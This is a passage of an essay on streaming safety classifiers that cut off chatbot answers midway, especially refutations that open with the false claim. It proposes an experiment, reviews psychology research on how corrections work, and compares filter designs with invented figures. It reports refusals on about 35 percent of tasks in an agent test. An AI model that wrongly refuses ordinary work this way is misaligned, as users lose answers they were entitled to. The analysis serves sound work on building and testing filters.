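
On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks, with switches to Opus 4.8 partway through. But a switch can happen between two steps of a task without interrupting a sentence. None of these figures measures how often filters stop an answer midway. Anthropic distinguishes blocks before any output from blocks midstream when it bills customers, so developers could count the two separately in their own records. They would still have to read the interrupted answers to see which ones were going to refute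 a false claim.

### A test with matched answers

A fairly small experiment could provide the missing number by comparing how often a classifier stops myth-first and fact-first answers. Both versions would have the same content, so any difference would come from the order.

1. Choose 400 false claims and a reliable explanation of why each is wrong. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) has suitable material, with reference explanations and five types of question for the same misinformation, from a direct request to verify it to a personal story.
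2. For each claim, have one model write a myth-first answer, a fact-first answer with the same facts and length, and an answer that opens like the myth-first one but never corrects the claim.
3. Mark the tokens at which the claim, any attribution and any refutation end.
4. Run the classifier on every prefix and record its score, then judge the complete answers with a full-response check.

The uncorrected answers are necessary because a classifier that never flagged anything would otherwise get a perfect result. Having one model write all three answers keeps the classifier from using writing style to predict the label, which was probably a problem in one of Lenin and colleagues' early attempts. An independent judge should also confirm the labels, as one did for their final pairs.

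The pattern of flags would point to the cause of a wrong stop:

| Myth-first, at some prefix | Myth-first, complete | Fact-first, at some prefix | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Accepted | Accepted | The check came before the refutation |
| Flagged | Flagged | Accepted | The classifier gives the opening too much weight |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | The rule covers any mention of the claim, or the classifier reacts to keywords |
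| Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | No wrong stop |

Running the whole test twice, once with a rule against answers that "contain" false claims and once with a rule against answers that assert them, would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of keywords. With 400 claims, a measured rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If the classifier flagged none of the 400 fact-first answers, the true rate for such answers would very likely be below 1 percent.

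Because the experiment records a score for every prefix, researchers could also use the scores to compare several filter designs without running the classifier again. They could require two flags in a row, wait 20 tokens before acting on a flag, or change the threshold, then count how many refutations and how many uncorrected false claims each design lets through. They could test a forecasting classifier on the same answers.

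To estimate the rate for a real service from this result, researchers would also need to know what share of the service's refutations open with the bare claim. *MedRedFlag*'s judging method could help, because it requires GPT-5 to quote the sentences that address each false assumption. Locating those sentences in the answer would show how far into the text the correction comes.

The computing time would be short. Checking every token in three 120-token answers for each of 400 claims, under two rules, would take 288,000 checks. At SentGuard's 36 milliseconds per check, they would finish in under three hours.

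## What readers believe when the correction is missing

The harm from wrongly stopping an answer depends on what the reader then believes. The earlier calculations used an invented figure, that an unrefuted false claim does five times as much harm as a refuted one. Psychologists have tested how well corrections work, mostly with news reports, headlines and common myths. Their participants read complete texts, so applying the results to a chatbot answer that stops midway is an extrapolation.

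### Relying on a claim after its correction

A correction usually reduces belief in a false claim, but the claim can still affect people's reasoning, even if they remember and accept the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), gives the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant. That person may still avoid the restaurant after learning that the report was wrong.

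In Johnson and Seifert's classic 1994 experiment, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire, a large difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

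In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. The false claim came in the sixth of 15 messages and the correction in the thirteenth. Participants then answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, by dividing ten points among four possible answers to each. Those who had read the claim gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original effect. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from very small to large.

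So about six points in 60 remained after the correction. The experiment can't show how many points the correction removed, because no group read the claim without the correction. Estimating how much worse an uncorrected claim is than a corrected one requires both numbers.

Later reviews agree that corrections work only partly. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections typically reduce belief in a false claim, but not to the level found in people who never encountered it. In *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (2022), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues report that corrected claims can still affect how much people will pay for a product.

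Their review gives two main explanations, both of which assume that the claim and the correction are stored together in memory. In the first, the reader never properly connects the correction to the claim. In the second, a later cue brings back the claim without the correction because the claim feels familiar.

The first explanation should be less of a problem for a complete voting answer, because the refutation follows the claim almost immediately. In the fire story, six other messages came between them. The second explanation is more worrying, because a user who sees another post about voting by text three weeks later may recognise the idea and forget that it was false. If the answer stopped at token 10, the user has no correction to connect to the claim or to recall later.

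Stopping at token 20 is probably not much better, even though the text by then attributes the claim to a post. Ecker and colleagues note that people often overlook, forget or confuse where they read something, so readers may forget "according to a post" before they forget the claim.

The effect may also be weaker for voting rules than for fires. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether retracted claims continue to affect people's impressions of a person. One possible reason is that a false claim lingers mainly when it fits with other information, for example by explaining what caused an event. The claim about flammable materials offered a cause for the fire, but the claim about voting by text doesn't explain anything the reader is trying to understand.

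### Claims the reader had never met

A user who asks "Is this post about voting by text true?" already knows the claim, but a user who asks "How can I vote?" may first learn of it from the answer. Familiarity makes claims more believable, which is called the illusory truth effect. Ecker and colleagues report that the effect can last for months and that prior knowledge does not prevent it. For example, "Deer meat is called veal" seems truer to people who have seen it before, even if they know that the right word is venison.

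A refutation repeats the claim, so researchers worried that it might spread the claim to new readers. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that hardly anyone had heard of. In the first experiment, one group saw fact-checks that repeated each false claim next to the word "FALSE" and a red cross, with no explanation, while a control group saw nothing. A week later, participants answered questions that indirectly measured their belief in the claims. Results varied somewhat, but over the three experiments the corrections did not leave people with stronger misconceptions than the control group had.

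The first experiment was designed to make it hard for corrections to work, since people easily forget a bare tag within a week. The voting answer also explains how to vote, so its correction should work at least as well. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It describes an attempt to replicate an earlier finding that a leaflet of vaccine myths and facts had strengthened the myths. This time, the corrections did not backfire.

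Laurent and colleagues describe a version of the fire experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group first read the false claim in its correction. The correction said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group later mentioned the paint and gas as often as the group that had first read the claim as fact. Either the correction had worked completely in both groups, or mentioning the materials was enough to make people think of them. A third group that never read about the materials would have shown which.

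On balance, it seems safe for a model to finish a refutation, even if the claim is new to the reader. The same evidence does not show that it is safe to stop the answer at token 10, when the reader has seen the claim but not the refutation. Lewandowsky and colleagues also advise against raising a myth that few people know. If the user asks only how to vote, the model should usually leave the post out, which also leaves nothing for the filter to flag.

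### Order and timing

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared corrections that put the myth first with corrections that put the fact first. They ran four experiments:

| Participants | Subject | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 US adults | Climate change | Immediately | No difference on two measures, fact-first better on a third |
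| 1,002 people on an online course | Climate change | At the end of the course | No difference |
| 99 online workers | Alcohol, the brain, flu and other topics | Immediately | No difference |
| 197 university students | The same topics | After one or three weeks | Myth-first slightly better |

The fact-first advantage in the first experiment came from a single question about what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97 percent. People who read the fact first estimated 89 percent on average, and those who read the myth first estimated 77 percent. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warn that a single question may be unreliable, and they found no difference between the two orders in the second experiment, which used more questions.

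In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' fourth experiment, the largest difference between formats accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in belief, on the measure they used. When they included a control condition with no correction, the figure was 28 percent. Whether readers get a correction matters far more than where it appears in the text. A filter that stops a myth-first answer before its refutation therefore does much more damage than the order of the answer could do by itself.

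These results seem to conflict with the handbook, which recommends starting with the fact. (Four of the six people who ran the experiments also helped write the handbook, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps.) Its full recipe has four parts:

1. State the fact, if a few clear words are enough.
2. Warn that a myth is coming, and mention it once.
3. Explain how the myth misleads.
4. State the fact again.

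The fact-first corrections in the third and fourth experiments did not return to the fact at the end. One of them explained that alcohol disturbs sleep and then ended, "It is a MYTH that alcohol promotes sleep", so readers saw the myth last. Recent information is often easier to remember, which may be why this format did slightly worse after a delay. Returning to the fact at the end might have avoided this disadvantage, but these experiments did not test that.

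Timing also mattered in a study of headlines. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after reading and rating it. A control group saw no tags. Everyone rated the same headlines again a week later, without tags.

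Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassification by 25.3 percent compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside it reduced misclassification by 8.6 percent. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6 percent in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7 percent in the other. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* also found that correcting a claim afterwards generally worked better than warning people in advance.

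This is weak evidence for myth-first answers, because tagged headlines are only loosely comparable to chatbot answers. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterward were not significantly better than tags shown alongside. Much of their advantage came from true headlines, which people were more likely to believe a week later. Participants had also just rated each headline, so they learned from the tag whether they had judged it correctly, and this kind of feedback helps memory. Chatbot users do not normally rate a sentence before reading the next one. A tag that says only "false" before a headline also gives the reader no fact to remember in its place, whereas a chatbot can start with the fact, such as "No US state lets you vote by text message."

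The result is more directly useful for designing notices. If a service keeps a flagged answer on the screen, a specific correction below the false sentence should work better than a warning at the top of the chat.

### Answers that stop or disappear

None of these experiments interrupted a text midway or deleted it after people had read it. The participants also read claims from fictional news reports or strangers' posts, whereas a chatbot user reads a reply to their own question. This may make a claim without its correction more convincing, since people tend to believe sources they consider credible. But an answer that stops after ten tokens looks broken, and the user may ask again or check elsewhere. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

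Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, class removal as a way to prevent people from seeing a false claim, and correction as a way to change what they believe after seeing it. If a service withdraws a claim after two seconds, some people may already have read it. The withdrawal keeps slower readers from reading the claim, but the others receive no correction.

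A deletion could make the claim more believable if the reader concludes that somebody wanted to hide it. The closest evidence concerns corrections that people distrust. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not backfire, even after a week. The researchers then chose stories in which readers had reason to doubt the correction, such as a denial from a city spokesperson. They found no backfire on rating scales, but they did find it in participants' written answers when they analysed those separately. Readers might similarly distrust a company that deletes its chatbot's answer about an election, but the comparison is limited because a deletion does not state that the claim is false.

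Deletions could also affect how much people trust the remaining answers. Brashier and colleagues mention the implied truth effect, in which "false" tags on some stories lead readers to assume that untagged stories are accurate. If users learn that a chatbot removes its false statements, they may trust everything it leaves on the screen, including Llama 2's invented "Vote by Text" service.

The 2020 experiments by Ecker and colleagues would be a good model for a direct test. In their first experiment, four groups saw the claims alone, the fact-checks alone, both, or neither. A version for chatbots could compare people who read the full voting answer, people whose answer stopped at token 10, people who saw the claim disappear, and people who never saw the claim. A fifth group could see a specific correction replace the claim. Asking about the belief immediately and again a week later would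 show whether any effect lasts.

### Comparing the options

Until someone runs such a test, a comparison of the designs has to use invented figures. As before, assume that a bare claim produces 1 unit of false belief, an endorsed claim 2 and a refuted claim 0.2. Suppose also that 80 percent of answers with this opening go on to refute the claim, and that 70 percent of users read the claim before the service deletes it.

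| What the service does | Average cost in false belief | What happens to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after showing the claim | 1 | Lost |
| Deletes the claim | 0.7 | Lost |
| Lets the answer continue | 0.56 | Kept |
| Stops before showing the claim | 0 | Lost |

The figure for continuing depends on the share $q$ of answers that refute the claim:

$$0.2q + 2(1-q) = 2 - 1.8q$$

At $q = 0.8$ this is 0.56. As in the earlier calculation, it falls below 1, the loss from stopping after display, once $q$ passes about 0.56. (The two 0.56 figures match only by coincidence.) Continuing beats deletion once $q$ passes about 0.72, so fast deletion is harder to beat than stopping and leaving the claim on the screen.

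Stopping before display looks best in the table because the cost column leaves out the value of the answer. Let $v$ be the harm to the user of losing a correct answer, on the same scale as that column. Stopping before display has a harm of $0.8v$, so continuing is better if $v$ is more than 0.7. In an election chatbot, where a wrong answer could make somebody lose their vote, an operator might well set $v$ below 0.7 and accept the lost answers. For a question about whether alcohol helps people sleep, the false belief does less damage, so the operator might prefer to continue.

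Two other options give a lower loss on these figures. If the service replaces the claim with the correct fact, the 70 percent who read the claim also read its refutation, and the loss is 0.14. However, the user still doesn't get the rest of the answer, and the service needs to have the correct fact. The service could instead hold the claim in a buffer until the refutation arrives, and discard the claim if none comes. This keeps the correct answers and gives a loss of 0.16, assuming the classifier always recognises a refutation and none arrives too late.

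The deletion figure is the least reliable, because it rests on the assumption that readers believe a claim just as much when it vanishes as when it stays on the screen. If the disappearance makes readers suspicious of the claim and cuts the harm by more than a fifth, deleting the claim is better than continuing. If it makes readers suspect censorship and increases the harm by more than about 43 percent, deleting the claim is worse than leaving it on the screen uncorrected.

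In both of Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments with a control condition, people believed the myths less after reading a correction than when they had read nothing about them. For common myths like these, which many people already believe, a refutation leaves the average reader better off than reading nothing, so the cost of a refuted claim should be negative. If that cost is −0.5, continuing has an average cost of zero and is better than stopping after display once $q$ passes 0.4. Stopping before display also looks worse, because the user keeps a misconception that the answer would have corrected.

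The case for continuing weakens over time. In the fourth experiment, belief in the corrected myths was higher after three weeks than after one. If the loss from a refuted claim rises to 0.5 as the correction fades, the threshold for $q$ rises to 0.67. At $q = 0.8$, continuing then has an expected loss of 0.8, which is still better than stopping after display but no longer better than deletion.

### Asking the model to put the fact first

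A developer can avoid much of this problem by instructing the model to state the correct fact before the myth. The instruction could follow the handbook's recipe, which is to open with the fact, mention the myth once with a warning, explain briefly, and end by repeating the fact. The model's own developer could also train it to do this by giving it pairs of answers with the same content and rewarding the one that puts the fact first.

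Fact-first answers could help filters a lot, because no prefix of such an answer asserts the false claim. If a classifier stops the answer anyway, it does little damage, because a user who has already read "No US state lets you vote by text message" knows the most important thing. The same is true if the connection fails or someone interrupts a voice assistant after the first sentence.

Fact-first answering also makes it easier to decide how to handle the answers that still open with a bare claim. In the earlier example, 5 percent of refutations opened this way, and about 53 percent of all answers that opened this way were refutations. If an instruction cut the 5 percent to 1 percent and changed nothing else, the 53 percent would fall to about 18 percent. Most answers that opened with a bare claim would then be real errors, so stopping them at once would be the better choice. The filter would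 still stop some refutations, but these would make up 0.9 percent of all answers instead of 4.5 percent.

The order makes little difference to readers, so the main reason for this remedy is its effect on filters. The slight disadvantage after a delay is a reason to include the closing fact, and an answer that survives interruption is worth one extra sentence. The fourth experiment also suggests caution about answers that consist entirely of debunking. Participants who had read only corrected myths about a topic later rated true statements about it as less true than control participants did. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect this may be an artefact of the test. Even so, an answer that refutes five voting myths should probably also include a clear explanation of how voting works.

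Some facts don't fit into an opening sentence. Whether someone can register on election day depends on the state, and alcohol can help people fall asleep but makes their sleep worse. In such cases, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest explaining why the myth is wrong before giving the facts. A model can still avoid opening with the bare claim, for example by starting with "That depends on your state" or "Only at first". This gives the filter some indication that a correction is coming, even though it doesn't contain the whole correction.

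The instruction to put the fact first also has little effect when the user chooses the order. If someone asks for a translation of a false post or a summary of a speech, the model has to reproduce the claims in roughly their original order. It could first say that the post is false, but a filter that checks each chunk alone may not see that warning together with the claim. Putting the fact first doesn't help with a classifier that reacts to keywords, or with a rule that forbids any answer containing the claim.

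Telling the model to begin with the fact does not help at all when the model itself makes the mistake, whether it corrects the mistake in the next sentence or carries on as Llama 2 did. It would still write the false sentence, because it generates that sentence as if it were the fact. More reasoning ahead of the answer might catch some of these mistakes before the reader sees them. For the rest, the service needs a filter with the voting rule built in, or a source to check the answer against.
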